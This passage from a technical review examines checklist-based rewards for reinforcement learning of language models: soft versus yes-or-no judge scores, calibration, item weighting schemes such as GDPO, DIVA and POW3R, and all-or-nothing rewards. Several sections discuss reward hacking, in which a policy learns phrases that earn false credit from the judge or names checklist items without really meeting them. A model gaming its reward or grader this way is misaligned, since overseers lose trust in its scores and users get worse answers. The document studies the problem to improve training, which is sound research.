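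Breaking a tie helps only if the difference in scores reflects a difference in quality. Suppose four responses all meet every item, and the judge's probabilities on item B are 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.98. With yes-or-no verdicts, all four get the same reward and the policy doesn't change. With soft scores, the rewards differ by at most 0.006, but GRPO divides by their standard deviation, so the advantages become −1.41, 0, 1.41 and 0. Training then favors the third response over the first because of a difference of two percentage points in the judge's confidence, and their advantages are as large as those of the best and worst responses in the original example.

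### Calibration

A judge is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often responses meet the item. Of the responses it gives a probability of 0.7, about 70% should meet the item. Removing sampling noise doesn't correct a miscalibrated judge, because the soft score only reproduces the wrong *p* more precisely.

A judge model can be confidently wrong, as a case from Liu and colleagues' training logs shows. The question was whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The checklist required a clear statement that they should not, but the response argued that they could. GPT-4o-mini's soft rating, which is its expected rating, was 4.99 out of 5, while DeepSeek, the other judge, gave 1.96. GPT-4o-mini had put almost all of its probability on the top rating, so using a soft rating did almost nothing to reduce the reward.

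Some calibration errors are harmless under GRPO. If a judge adds 0.1 to its probability on an item for every response in the group, the addition cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean. Errors that differ between responses or between items do matter. Suppose a judge's probabilities are close to 0 or 1 on a headings item but always between 0.4 and 0.6 on a tone item. Two responses can then differ by almost the full weight of the headings item, but by at most a fifth of the weight of the tone item. Soft scores therefore reduce the influence of items that are hard for the judge. That may be sensible if the judge's answers on those items are guesses, but they can also be the items that matter most.

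Calibration also determines whether it is fair to treat a probability as partial credit. A response either meets an item like "recommends starting with about 150 milliequivalents" or doesn't. If the judge is calibrated, a probability of 0.45 gives the right reward on average over many such cases, although it is wrong in each one. But a response can partly meet an item like "explains the risks of correcting too fast", and nothing in the judge's training ensures that its probability of yes is 0.5 when the explanation is half complete.

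Partial credit can make a model worse when the score measures the wrong thing. Besides judges, Su and colleagues tested rewards from simple rules. One rule gave 1 if the reference answer appeared in the response and 0 otherwise, while a soft version measured the share of words that the two had in common. With one of the training algorithms, accuracy on school maths rose from 43.4% to 57.2% under the yes-or-no rule but fell from 43.4% to 41.7% under the soft version. The researchers think this was probably because extra words lowered the scores of correct answers.

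### Arguments about reward hacking

The policy can exploit both yes-or-no verdicts and soft scores. No experiment appears to have tested which is worse for a checklist reward.

Soft scores reward responses that only hint at meeting an item. In the example, a response that raises the judge's probability on item B from 0.05 to 0.45, perhaps by mentioning the topic without answering, gains 0.12, which is more than it would gain by fully meeting item C or item D, worth 0.1 each. Soft scores also reward further increases in the judge's probability after a response has met the item. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 adds another 0.027, and the policy may get it by adding real detail or by finding phrases that make the judge more confident.

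Taking the more probable answer removes both incentives but creates others. Below 0.5 the reward doesn't change, so a response that makes real progress and moves from 0.05 to 0.45 gets nothing for it. *BOW* (2025), which trains models to reason about the next word in a text, similarly notes that hit-or-miss rewards can't distinguish a near miss from a wild guess. At the threshold, the reward jumps. Moving from 0.45 to 0.55 adds 0.3 to the reward with a verdict and 0.03 with a soft score, so a phrase that makes the judge only slightly more favorable to a borderline response can add ten times as much with a verdict.

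Sampled yes-or-no verdicts also reward hints. Their average equals *p*, so they give the same 0.12 on average as the soft score, with more noise. To stop rewarding hints, a developer has to use the judge's more probable answer instead of sampling one.

The main experiments on reward hacking, in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* and *Rubric Dropout* (2026), can't settle the question because they score every item as 0 or 1. They do show that yes-or-no verdicts don't prevent hacking.

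### Small judges and probes

Xie and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of ways to read a judge's output, because they wanted to replace large, expensive judges with small ones. They used science questions and checklists from Gunjal and colleagues' dataset and treated GPT-4o's verdicts as correct. They measured agreement with those verdicts by *macro-F1*, which is 1 for a perfect judge. An F1 score combines the share of a judge's yeses that are right with the share of the true yeses it finds. Macro-F1 averages this with the same score for the noes, so a judge can't do well by saying yes to everything.

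| Size of the judge model | Generated verdict | Log-probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 4 billion | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

The smallest probe agreed with GPT-4o more often than the largest model did with either of the other methods. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote its verdicts, it wrongly accepted an item in 33.7% of all decisions and wrongly rejected one in 4.2%. The probe wrongly accepted an item in 6.7% and wrongly rejected one in 9.0%. For example, one question was about the main process that releases energy in stars. The response named the fusion of hydrogen into helium but didn't explain that fusion converts mass into energy, which the item also required. The written verdict was yes, while GPT-4o's and the probe's were both no.

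Xie and colleagues turned every probability into a yes or no before computing macro-F1, so these scores don't show that probabilities are better than verdicts. Given the same prompt, a judge that assigns "Yes" a higher probability than "No" would also write "Yes" if it gave the more probable of the two answers. The 4-billion-parameter model's increase from 0.496 to 0.738 must therefore come from something else, such as the wording of the prompts. One prompt required a 0 or 1 in a box, and the other required "Yes" or "No".

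The probe's advantage probably comes largely from its training on GPT-4o's verdicts. On a second dataset, where every checklist had six items in the same format, Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned the judge models on such verdicts. This raised the weighted accuracy of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's written answers from 0.518 to 0.902, compared with 0.875 for the probe on the original model. On the science questions, fine-tuning raised the macro-F1 of the model's written answers only to 0.708, still well below the probe's score.

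A separate test measured errors in the total reward, for which the researchers kept the probabilities. The test also included two other models' responses to the science questions. With the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, the reward based on written verdicts differed from GPT-4o's by 0.471 on average. Using log-probabilities reduced the difference slightly, to 0.405, while training a probe reduced it to 0.224.

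Xie and colleagues then used some of these judges to train a 4-billion-parameter base model with GRPO on 1,600 science prompts, with four responses per prompt. Only the judge changed between runs. GPT-4o scored the trained models on 100 other prompts, where the base model scored 0.232 before training. They also looked at the rewards of 32 responses from late in each of three runs.

| Training judge | Mean reward late in training | Standard deviation within groups | Policy's score from GPT-4o |
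|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, 1.7 billion parameters | 0.911 | 0.032 | 0.643 |
| Probe, 8 billion | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 0.506 |
| Generated verdict, 8 billion | 0.706 | 0.102 | 0.594 |

The small probe produced the best policy and needed 2.3 hours of judging time instead of 25. Its training labels cost about $2.43. In a blind comparison of 100 cases, members of the research team preferred the resulting policy's answer in 72 and the untrained model's in 6. The policy also improved on GPQA-Diamond, from 33.5% to 38.8%.

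But the difference between 0.643 and 0.594 is weak evidence about whether probabilities or verdicts make better rewards. The 95% intervals, 0.573 to 0.708 and 0.523 to 0.662, overlap for most of their length, and there was only one training run per judge. The judges also differed in size, and only the probe had learned from GPT-4o's verdicts, which gave it an advantage because GPT-4o also graded the final test. Xie and colleagues don't report two runs that would have been more informative: one with the probe's output converted to 0 or 1, and one with log-probabilities as the reward.

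The 8-billion-parameter probe shows how soft scores can fail during training. It agreed best with GPT-4o on fixed responses, but late in training it gave almost every response the maximum reward. GPT-4o scored the resulting policy at only 0.506 and gave 0 to one of the policy's answers, which contained repeated fragments of chat formatting. Xie and colleagues suggest that the nearly equal rewards left GRPO with little to learn from. The effect could be worse in standard GRPO, because dividing by a standard deviation of 0.0005 turns tiny differences in the probe's output into full-sized advantages.

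The result also means that agreement with a stronger judge on a fixed set of responses is not enough to choose a judge for training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also studies how this agreement relates to the quality of the trained policy, but does not try to establish which kinds of judge error make the policy worse.

*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the yes-or-no verdict but uses the judge's internal computation to work out how much each word of the response contributed to it, and divides the item's reward among the words accordingly. On a set of research questions, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained this way scored 68.9, compared with 65.9 when every word received the same credit.

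### From three levels to two

StepFun moved in the opposite direction, from partial credit to yes-or-no verdicts. According to the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report*, its judge at first graded each item as fully, partially or not satisfied, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. StepFun found that strong models agreed less with one another, and with human experts, when the grade was "partially satisfied", and then reduced the three levels to two. For an ordinary item, "partially satisfied" now counts as 0, a principle StepFun calls "no reward unless fully satisfied". For an item that describes a fault, it counts as 1, so the response gets the full penalty.

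In the running example, suppose the judge decides Response 1 partially satisfies item B. With three levels, Response 1 would score 0.85 and beat Response 2, which has 0.8. Under StepFun's rule, its score drops back to 0.7.

The new rule merges "partially met" with "missed", so disagreement between judges over which of the two applies to an ordinary item no longer affects the reward. But disagreement over whether a response meets the item fully or partially now changes the reward by the item's whole weight instead of half. The rule therefore reduces noise only if the first kind of disagreement is common enough to outweigh the second.

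StepFun says that the two-level reward is more discriminative and speeds up training, but it gives poor agreement between judges as the reason, not a comparison of training runs. StepFun trained the model without partial credit but tested it with partial credit, since the model's score of 61.42 on ResearchRubrics comes from three-level grading.

### Experiments with binary and soft rewards

No published experiment appears to have compared training a policy on yes-or-no verdicts for each checklist item with training it on probabilities, while keeping the checklists and judge the same. The closest evidence comes from rewards based on a single question.

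Su and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on exam questions with reference answers. The judge saw the last line of the response and said whether it matched the reference. They tried two judges, a 72-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter one trained on the larger model's verdicts, with three training algorithms related to GRPO. For each combination they used the verdict in one run and the probability in another. These are the accuracies on college-level questions from many subjects:

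| Training algorithm | Judge | Verdict | Soft score |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 72 billion parameters | 26.6 | 30.3 |
| REINFORCE | 7 billion | 27.3 | 31.2 |
| REINFORCE++ | 72 billion | 30.3 | 28.8 |
| REINFORCE++ | 7 billion | 29.1 | 29.0 |
| RLOO | 72 billion | 28.4 | 30.6 |
| RLOO | 7 billion | 28.1 | 30.0 |

The soft score did better in four of the six pairs and worse in two, with an average gain of 1.7 points. On school maths, no pair differed by more than 0.8 points. Su and colleagues attribute this to the judge's confidence. Maths answers are easy to match, so the judge's probabilities are close to 0 or 1, while it is less certain about answers in other subjects. That fits the variance formula, in which the soft score has little noise to remove when *p* is near 0 or 1.

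The evidence is limited. Su and colleagues give one result for each setting, so some of the differences may be chance. The 72-billion-parameter model also graded the final test, although its verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's. The researchers standardized rewards over a whole batch of prompts, which doesn't magnify small differences within a group the way GRPO does.

How the reward uses the judge's probability can also matter. In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026), GRPO trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to get a yes from a judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, that was asked whether it had written the response itself. This improved the model's accuracy, because the judge was more likely to say yes to correct answers. The paper compared several functions of the judge's probability as the reward, and the logarithm gave the largest improvement. The logarithm gives more weight to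 differences among poor responses, since going from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as going from 0.5 to 1. In a checklist, it would also let one item with a very low probability greatly reduce the whole reward, so the result may not apply to checklists.

Liu and colleagues come closer to a checklist reward, but their judges gave one rating for the whole list. They combined the ratings of two judges, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, weighting each by the judge's confidence, 1 / (1 + variance), where the variance is that of the judge's probabilities over the five ratings. A judge split evenly between 4 and 5 has an expected rating of 4.5, a variance of 0.25 and a confidence of 0.8. If the other judge puts all its probability on 2, its confidence is 1, and the combined rating is (0.8 × 4.5 + 1 × 2) / 1.8 = 3.1, compared with a plain average of 3.25. In some runs they also set the advantage to zero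 for responses on which the two judges differed by more than 30% of the rating scale.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone, whole-number ratings | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini alone, whole-number ratings | 33.9% |
| Both judges, soft ratings | 33.0% |
| Both judges, whole-number ratings, without disputed responses | 29.5% |
| Both judges, soft ratings, without disputed responses | 36.4% |

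In the last two rows, soft ratings scored almost 7 points higher than whole-number ratings, but the gap may not be due to soft ratings alone. The soft ratings also used a scale of 1 to 5 instead of 1 to 10, and only the soft version weighted the judges by confidence. Without the filter for disputed responses, soft ratings from both judges did slightly worse than either judge alone. The best combination's lead doesn't seem to be just an artifact of the grader, since a judge from another developer also ranked it first, with 35.5%.

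When Liu and colleagues measured confidence by the probability of the most likely rating instead of the variance, the score on a sample of 1,000 prompts fell from 33.6% to 21.4%, below the untrained model's 26.6%. The choice of confidence measure may be critical, or results may vary a good deal from one training run to the next. We can't tell which from the published intervals, because they reflect only the choice of test prompts.

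## How item weights act during training

The reward depends on the judge's answers and on each item's weight, which is the number of points it is worth. An item's influence on training depends on its weight and on how much the responses in the group differ on it. Item A in the four-response example has half the total weight but contributes nothing, because every response meets it.

### Written weights and effective weights

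Write *p* for an item's *pass rate*, the share of responses in the group that meet it. The total weight in the reward's denominator cancels when GRPO computes the advantages, as *Rubric Dropout* proves for any denominator that the whole group shares. The advantage is then proportional to

w₁(v₁ − p₁) + w₂(v₂ − p₂) + … + wₖ(vₖ − pₖ)

A yes-or-no verdict with pass rate *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), so an item with weight *w* adds *w*²*p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the points. This is a better guide to the item's influence than its written weight. In the example, the two look very different:

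| Item | Weight | Share of the points | Pass rate | w²p(1 − p) | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 3 | 30% | 0.25 | 1.69 | 79% |
| C | 1 | 10% | 0.25 | 0.19 | 9% |
| D (headings) | 1 | 10% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 12% |

The last column leaves out covariances, which measure whether responses that meet one item also tend to meet another. The four contributions add up to about 2.1, but the actual variance is 1.25, because the one response that meets B misses C and D. Some methods, including *MatrixReward* (2026), adjust the weights to account for such correlations.

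Because the formula squares the weight, doubling a weight quadruples the item's contribution. A heavy item can therefore contribute more than a light one even when the policy almost always passes it. At a pass rate of 95%, an item of weight 5 still contributes about 1.2, nearly five times as much as the headings item at 50%. It contributes less than the headings item only when its pass rate exceeds about 99%.

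These are averages over many groups. If the policy meets an item 95% of the time and groups have eight responses, all eight will meet it in about two-thirds of groups, and the item then has no influence on the update. In the remaining groups, usually only one response misses it and loses all 5 points.

### Items that every response meets or misses

An item that every response in the group meets is *saturated*. It contributes nothing itself, but it changes how much the other items matter. Responses 3 and 4 in the example differ only in their headings, which are worth one point. The standard deviation of the points is about 1.12, so their advantages differ by 0.89.

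Suppose Response 4 had also missed item A. The standard deviation would rise to 3.11, and the headings would make a difference of only 0.32. Response 3's advantage would rise from −0.45 to +0.24, although the response hasn't changed. So as the policy learns the heavy items, GRPO gives more influence to the light ones. In the variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the headings add 0.1 to the reward in both cases.

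An item that every response misses has no influence either. Yazdani and colleagues found that 52.3% to 80.5% of items, depending on the dataset and policy, got the same verdict for every response in a group. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that many important items are saturated or out of reach, and that the items that separate responses aren't necessarily those with the largest weights.

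A saturated item's lack of influence isn't necessarily a problem. The policy already meets the item, and a later response that misses it loses the item's full weight, so the written weight still protects what the policy has learned. An out-of-reach item is harder to deal with, because no weight can help until at least one response meets it.

### Where weights come from

Weights can come from experts, a language model, or fixed categories. Viswanathan and colleagues use a language model. Gunjal and colleagues use fixed categories and mention learned weights as a possibility. They argue that weights are needed because some requirements matter more than others, and that factual correctness must outweigh clarity of style.

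Grouping items can change their weights in ways that are easy to miss. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained models to use software tools safely. They divided each checklist into four dimensions: tool choice, tool inputs, safety of the final response, and helpfulness. Each dimension's score is a weighted average of its items, and the reward is based on a weighted average of the four scores. A language model wrote the items for each task, but the dimension weights, between 0 and 3, were the same for every task of a given type, such as harmful or harmless requests. The researchers chose these weights by comparing alternatives in training, and note that fixed weights make the reward reproducible.

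With this design, an item's weight depends on how many other items share its dimension. If a dimension of weight 3 has six equal items, each has a weight of 0.5. If a dimension of weight 1 has a single item, that item has a weight of 1, twice that of any item in the dimension meant to matter more.

For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the reward as a whole reduced the average risk score on four safety tests from 52.7% to 15.9%, while a simpler rule-based reward reduced it to 24.2%. Accuracy on a test of ordinary tool use fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. This comparison doesn't show how much the weights contributed, because the two rewards differ in many other ways.

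Expert weights can be wrong too. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 checklists that human experts had written for two benchmarks, GDPval and Terminal-Bench. For each task, GPT-5.5 invented five expert profiles, which for a task on emergency heart care included a cardiologist, a paramedic and a documentation auditor. This simulated panel voted on whether each item was essential, and the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the votes and the human experts' weights.

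The correlation was negative for 10 of 48 checklists. In those 10, items that the panel considered less essential tended to carry more points. The total is probably 48 rather than 60 because the correlation is undefined when all the items in a checklist have the same weight or the same number of votes.

This is a warning sign more than a measured error rate. The panel is one model in five roles, so when it disagrees with the human expert, the panel may be wrong. Five voters can also produce only six vote counts per item, so ties are common, and one or two unusual votes can give a short checklist a negative correlation.

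Aich and colleagues also measure how much of its score a response can keep after missing one essential item. If A and B are the essential items in the running example, a response that misses only B keeps 70% of the points. If C is essential too, a response that misses only C keeps 90%. A checklist's weights can therefore put the items in the right order and still take off few points for missing an essential one.

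A wrong weight affects training only when responses differ on the item. The variance the item contributes is proportional to the square of its weight, so if the headings item should have a weight of 1 but is given 3, it contributes nine times as much variance as intended.

### Reducing the weight of an easy item

Some items are much easier to learn than others, and a developer might lower the weights of the easy ones to keep the policy from concentrating on them. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this at NVIDIA with two rewards that a program could check. A 7-billion-parameter model earned one reward for answering a maths problem correctly and another for using no more than 4,000 tokens, the word pieces that language models read and write. The length limit was much easier to learn. In the training curves for a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about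 100 steps, while accuracy fell at first.

Reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had almost no effect. On AIME, a competition maths test, the share of answers over the limit changed by 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points with GRPO. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased that share.

The advantage formula suggests why. Between two correct answers, the shorter one gets the higher reward at any positive weight, so the policy still learns to be brief. Once it does, the item is saturated and its weight no longer matters. A weight matters most when meeting one item makes another harder to meet, as when a difficult problem needs a long answer. It does not set a target for how often the policy should meet an item. Liu, Dong and colleagues got more predictable control by giving the length reward only to correct answers.

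Their main proposal, GDPO, is to standardize each reward separately before adding them. For checklist items, the advantage would be proportional to the sum of

w × (v − p) / √(p(1 − p))

followed by another normalization over the whole batch of prompts. Each item on which the responses differ then contributes *w*² to the variance, whatever its pass rate, so the written weights determine the relative influence of all the items that aren't unanimous.

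GDPO also preserves some information that GRPO discards. Suppose there are two responses and two yes-or-no rewards, and the first response earns neither reward. GRPO gives the same pair of advantages whether the second response earns one reward or both. GDPO gives advantages twice as large when the second response earns both.

Over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% on a tool-use test after training with GDPO and 30.2% after GRPO. Another model of that size scored 29.8% on AIME before training, 29.4% after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. Both methods reduced the share of answers over the length limit, from 91.5% to 6.5% with GDPO and 10.8% with GRPO.

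These experiments used two or three rewards, all checked by programs, so the results may not carry over to a judge with a long checklist. Dividing by √(*p*(1 − *p*)) gives rare verdicts a large effect. If only one response in a group of 16 meets an item, its standardized score on that item is 3.9, compared with 1 when half the group meets it. The response still scores 3.9 if the judge gave that single yes by mistake.

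### Weights that change with the group

Other methods recalculate the weights during training to favor items that the policy can still learn from. The simplest is DIVA, which Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Check Your Work*. It replaces an item's weight with the variance of its scores across the responses. For yes-or-no verdicts, leaving out a small constant, this is

weight = p(1 − p)

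Items on which all the responses agree already have no effect in GRPO, so DIVA gives extra weight to disagreement a second time. An item's contribution to the variance becomes the cube of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its pass rate. An item with a pass rate of 50% then contributes about 21 times as much as one at 90%, compared with 2.8 times under equal fixed weights.

POW3R, the method of Tyagi and colleagues, keeps the human weights and multiplies them by a factor that depends on the contrast between responses. In the version that Yazdani and colleagues give, contrast is √(*p*(1 − *p*)) and the factor is

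multiplier = (1 − λ) + λ × (item's contrast / average contrast in its category)

The average uses the human weights, and λ sets how strongly contrast affects the result. Each multiplier stays between fixed upper and lower limits. All multipliers start at 1. After each pass through the training data, POW3R moves them part of the way toward their new values. The final reward is the average of the scores for each category of items.

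Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CompoWorld*, instead give more weight to items that few responses meet:

weight = λ + (1 − p), with λ = 0.01

One model was trained to complete tasks across several software services, such as looking up a record and then notifying a customer. After an initial stage of learning from examples, it usually met the easy checklist items but often failed to complete the whole task, so further training was meant to concentrate on the items it still missed.

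The table shows how these methods would score the four responses. DIVA and *CompoWorld* ignore the written weights. The POW3R row is calculated with all the items in one category, λ set to 0.5 and the new multipliers applied immediately. The GDPO row is rescaled to make it comparable with the others.

| Method | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 0.45 | 1.34 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
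| GDPO | 0.39 | 1.40 | −0.51 | −1.28 |
| POW3R | 0.49 | 1.29 | −0.40 | −1.39 |
| DIVA | 1.40 | −0.20 | 0.20 | −1.40 |
| *CompoWorld* | 1.39 | 0.27 | −0.27 | −1.39 |

DIVA makes the biggest change. Response 2 ranks first under the written weights, but with DIVA it ranks third and training makes it less likely. The headings item has the largest weight under DIVA only because the group is evenly split on it.

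POW3R changes little here. It halves the weight of A, but A already had no influence on this group. The other three items get similar multipliers, between 1.47 and 1.62, and dividing by the standard deviation removes most of the increase they share. *RuACT* (2026) uses a simpler version for comparison, with a multiplier of 1 + 2*p*(1 − *p*) computed from the current group. That multiplier ranges only from 1 to 1.5, so it would also change little in this example.

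Averaging over categories can change an item's weight much more. Suppose the headings item is alone in a "style" category, while A, B and C are in a "content" category. The headings item is then worth half the reward instead of a tenth. Even with every multiplier at 1, Response 3 would score 0.78 and Response 2 only 0.44.

POW3R's memory can also weaken the penalty when the policy starts to forget a saturated item. If A's multiplier is still 0.5 the next time the prompt comes up, a response that misses A loses 2.5 points instead of 5. The lower weight makes no difference while every response meets A.

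The weighting in *CompoWorld* would carry a different risk if a language model did the judging, because it gives the most weight to items that few responses meet, and a yes on those items is more likely to be false. Suppose the judge wrongly answers yes for 5% of the responses that miss an item and never wrongly answers no. About 5% of its yeses are then false on an item that half the responses meet, compared with almost half on an item that only 5% meet. *CompoWorld* avoids this problem because programs check its items.

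The evidence for both DIVA and *CompoWorld* is limited. Cook and colleagues report that DIVA improved an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 11.8%, and that it outperformed both other checklist methods and reward models that give one overall score. But when Yazdani and colleagues compared it with fixed weights on four sets of checklists, DIVA earned an average of 73.1% of the available points and fixed weights earned 73.8%. That measure counts the written weights that DIVA ignores, which puts DIVA at a disadvantage.

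In *CompoWorld*, the model first learned from examples, and reinforcement learning then raised its average score on eight benchmarks by another 1.2 points. Reinforcement learning helped on some benchmarks and slightly lowered the score on one about banking support. Yang and colleagues attribute most of their model's improvement to the examples.

### Real differences and judge noise

A pass rate of 50% can mean that half the responses meet an item, or that the judge is guessing. Suppose the judge gives five verdicts on each of four responses. On one item the responses receive 5, 5, 0 and 0 yeses, and on another they receive 3, 2, 3 and 2. Both items have a pass rate of 50%, so DIVA and POW3R would treat them the same, even though only the first clearly separates the responses.

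*RAR²* uses repeated verdicts to distinguish the two cases. The variance of a single verdict has two parts: real differences between responses in the judge's probability of saying yes, and random variation when the judge looks at the same response again. Averaging *K* verdicts leaves the first part unchanged and divides the second by *K*. The reliability of an item is therefore

reliability = variance between responses / (variance between responses + judge noise / K)

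A statistical model estimates the probability that an item's reliability is at least one half, meaning that the real differences are at least as large as the remaining noise. If this probability is below a chosen threshold, *RAR²* leaves the item out of the reward for that group. The other items keep their original weights. The method also keeps an item when there is too little evidence to decide, or when the developer has marked it as one that always counts.

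The experiments trained two Qwen3 models with 16 responses per prompt. The judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, gave five verdicts per item. The training tasks and held-out tasks came from the same medical, legal, financial and other professional benchmarks. The scores below are averages over the held-out tasks, with three runs per method.

| Weights | 4-billion-parameter policy | 30-billion-parameter policy |
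|---|---|---|
| Fixed, all items | 30.62 | 43.85 |
| POW3R | 32.10 | 45.61 |
| Fixed, reliable items only (*RAR²*) | 33.71 | 47.51 |

The fixed-weight runs also averaged repeated verdicts, so the gain from *RAR²* doesn't come only from asking the judge more often. On the medical tasks, more than 40% of the items were unstable. *RAR²*'s advantage over POW3R was largest when the judge did little reasoning, which is consistent with some of the contrast that POW3R rewards being noise.

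A more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate. When the judge always took its most probable next word, its verdicts became more stable, but agreement with human experts was more than 15% lower than when it sampled and reasoned at length. Similarly, *RAR²* can't detect a mistake that the judge makes every time, so an item looks perfectly reliable even if a certain phrase always gets a false yes.

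### Why POW3R can help on one measure and hurt on another

POW3R does better than fixed weights in several comparisons on tasks like those used in training. Tyagi and colleagues tested three models on two datasets and report that POW3R did better than ordinary GRPO in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same level in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. *RAR²* reports gains of about 1.5 and 1.8 points. Yazdani and colleagues found a gain of 0.9 points on held-out prompts from the training datasets, using a 4-billion-parameter policy and one run per method.

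*Rubric Dropout* reports the opposite result on an outside test. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical checklists with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then graded the model's answers on HealthBench-Hard, whose prompts and checklists come from a different source. The paper also measures false credit, the share of items that the training judge accepted and the stronger judge rejected.

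| Measure | Fixed weights | POW3R |
|---|---|---|
| Points on the training datasets' held-out prompts (Yazdani and colleagues) | 73.8% | 74.7% |
| HealthBench-Hard, average over steps 400–600 (*Rubric Dropout*) | 28.2% | 27.0% |
| False credit, same steps (*Rubric Dropout*) | 40.4% | 42.2% |
| HealthBench-Hard, best checkpoint (*Rubric Dropout*) | 31.2% | 31.0% |

POW3R's 27.0% was the lowest score of any method that *Rubric Dropout* tested in this setting. The results are compatible because they measure different things at different points in training. Yazdani and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the judge and picked the checkpoint that did best on validation prompts. With fixed weights, that checkpoint came between steps 50 and 130. The HealthBench-Hard average covers steps 400 to 600, well after the score with fixed weights peaked at about step 240. At their best checkpoints, POW3R and fixed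 weights were almost equal on HealthBench-Hard too. POW3R fell behind because its score dropped further afterwards.

*Rubric Dropout* suggests that POW3R puts more pressure on the items that the policy is learning to exploit. Suppose the policy finds a phrase that gets a false yes from the judge on some item. At first only one response in 16 contains the phrase, and the item's contrast is 0.24. When half the responses contain it, the contrast reaches its maximum of 0.5. Contrast also rises this way when the policy makes real progress on a difficult item, so POW3R raises the item's weight in both cases. This would speed up reward hacking as well as real learning.

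Faster learning alone could also explain the result, since POW3R may be further along the same path of improvement and decline by step 500. Comparing the two methods at equal levels of false credit would help distinguish these explanations, but *Rubric Dropout* reports such a comparison only for its own method.

The contrast multipliers' contribution to either result is also uncertain. In the version Yazdani and colleagues describe, a prompt's multipliers stay at 1 until the policy sees the prompt a second time. In their three larger datasets, one pass through the 5,000 training prompts takes about 156 steps, and the best fixed-weight checkpoints came before the end of that pass. If the best POW3R checkpoints also came before then, the gain on those datasets came from averaging over categories or from chance. The 600 steps in *Rubric Dropout* cover about 1.3 passes, so the same version of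 POW3R would have used its new multipliers only from about step 460.

The gain on familiar tasks has more support than the loss on the outside test. *RAR²* found the gain with two policies and three runs of each, while the loss on HealthBench-Hard is a 1.2-point difference between single runs.

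## Vetoes, dependencies and other ways to combine items

A weighted sum lets a response make up for missing one item by meeting others, whatever the weights. In the running example, items A, B, C and D have weights 5, 3, 1 and 1. A response that meets only A scores 0.5, the same as one that meets only B, C and D. GRPO gives both the same advantage, even if A is the one thing the user needed to know.

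Gunjal and colleagues told the model that wrote their checklists to label an item essential if its "omission invalidates the response". The weighted sum doesn't enforce this. Essential items have a weight of 1.0 and optional items 0.3, so meeting four optional items adds more to the score than meeting one essential item.

A sum also gives the same reward for an item however hard it is to meet, so the policy has an incentive to favor easy items. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this incentive before any training by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescoring them. Naming a concrete item from the checklist without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Reweighting the checklist didn't solve the problem in training. The policy scored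 25.3 on the physicians' consensus items, compared with 26.0 before.

### All-or-nothing rewards

The strictest alternative multiplies the verdicts instead of adding them:

reward = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₖ

Under an all-or-nothing reward, a response earns 1 if it meets every item and 0 otherwise, so meeting one item can't make up for missing another. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) compared this reward with the fraction of items met and with the average of the two. They trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. One fine-tuned copy of the model wrote the checklists, and another, trained on human verdicts, was the judge. They tested on their own benchmark of 1,645 conversations with checklists written by human experts. It covers complex single requests, instructions from earlier in a conversation, and system prompts, which are a developer's standing instructions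 to the model.

| Reward | Complex requests | Earlier instructions | System prompts | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Fraction of items met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Average of the two | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |

All-or-nothing had the best average, but the fractional reward did 8 points better on earlier instructions. On complex requests, the fractional reward left the model 11 points worse than before training. The last row gives an average of 55.7, but its three scores average 52.8. If those scores are correct, the mixed reward came last, not second. He et al. call the comparison preliminary.

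They give two possible reasons for the result. The first is that the benchmark counts a response as a success only if it meets every item, which is also the condition for earning the all-or-nothing reward. This is plausible, and it means the result may not hold on tests that give partial credit. They also suggest that the fractional reward is noisier because the judge makes mistakes on individual items. That is less convincing, since both rewards use the same verdicts and a single wrong "no" removes the whole all-or-nothing reward. If a judge wrongly answers "no" 2% of the time, independently on each of ten items, about 18% of perfect responses lose that reward.

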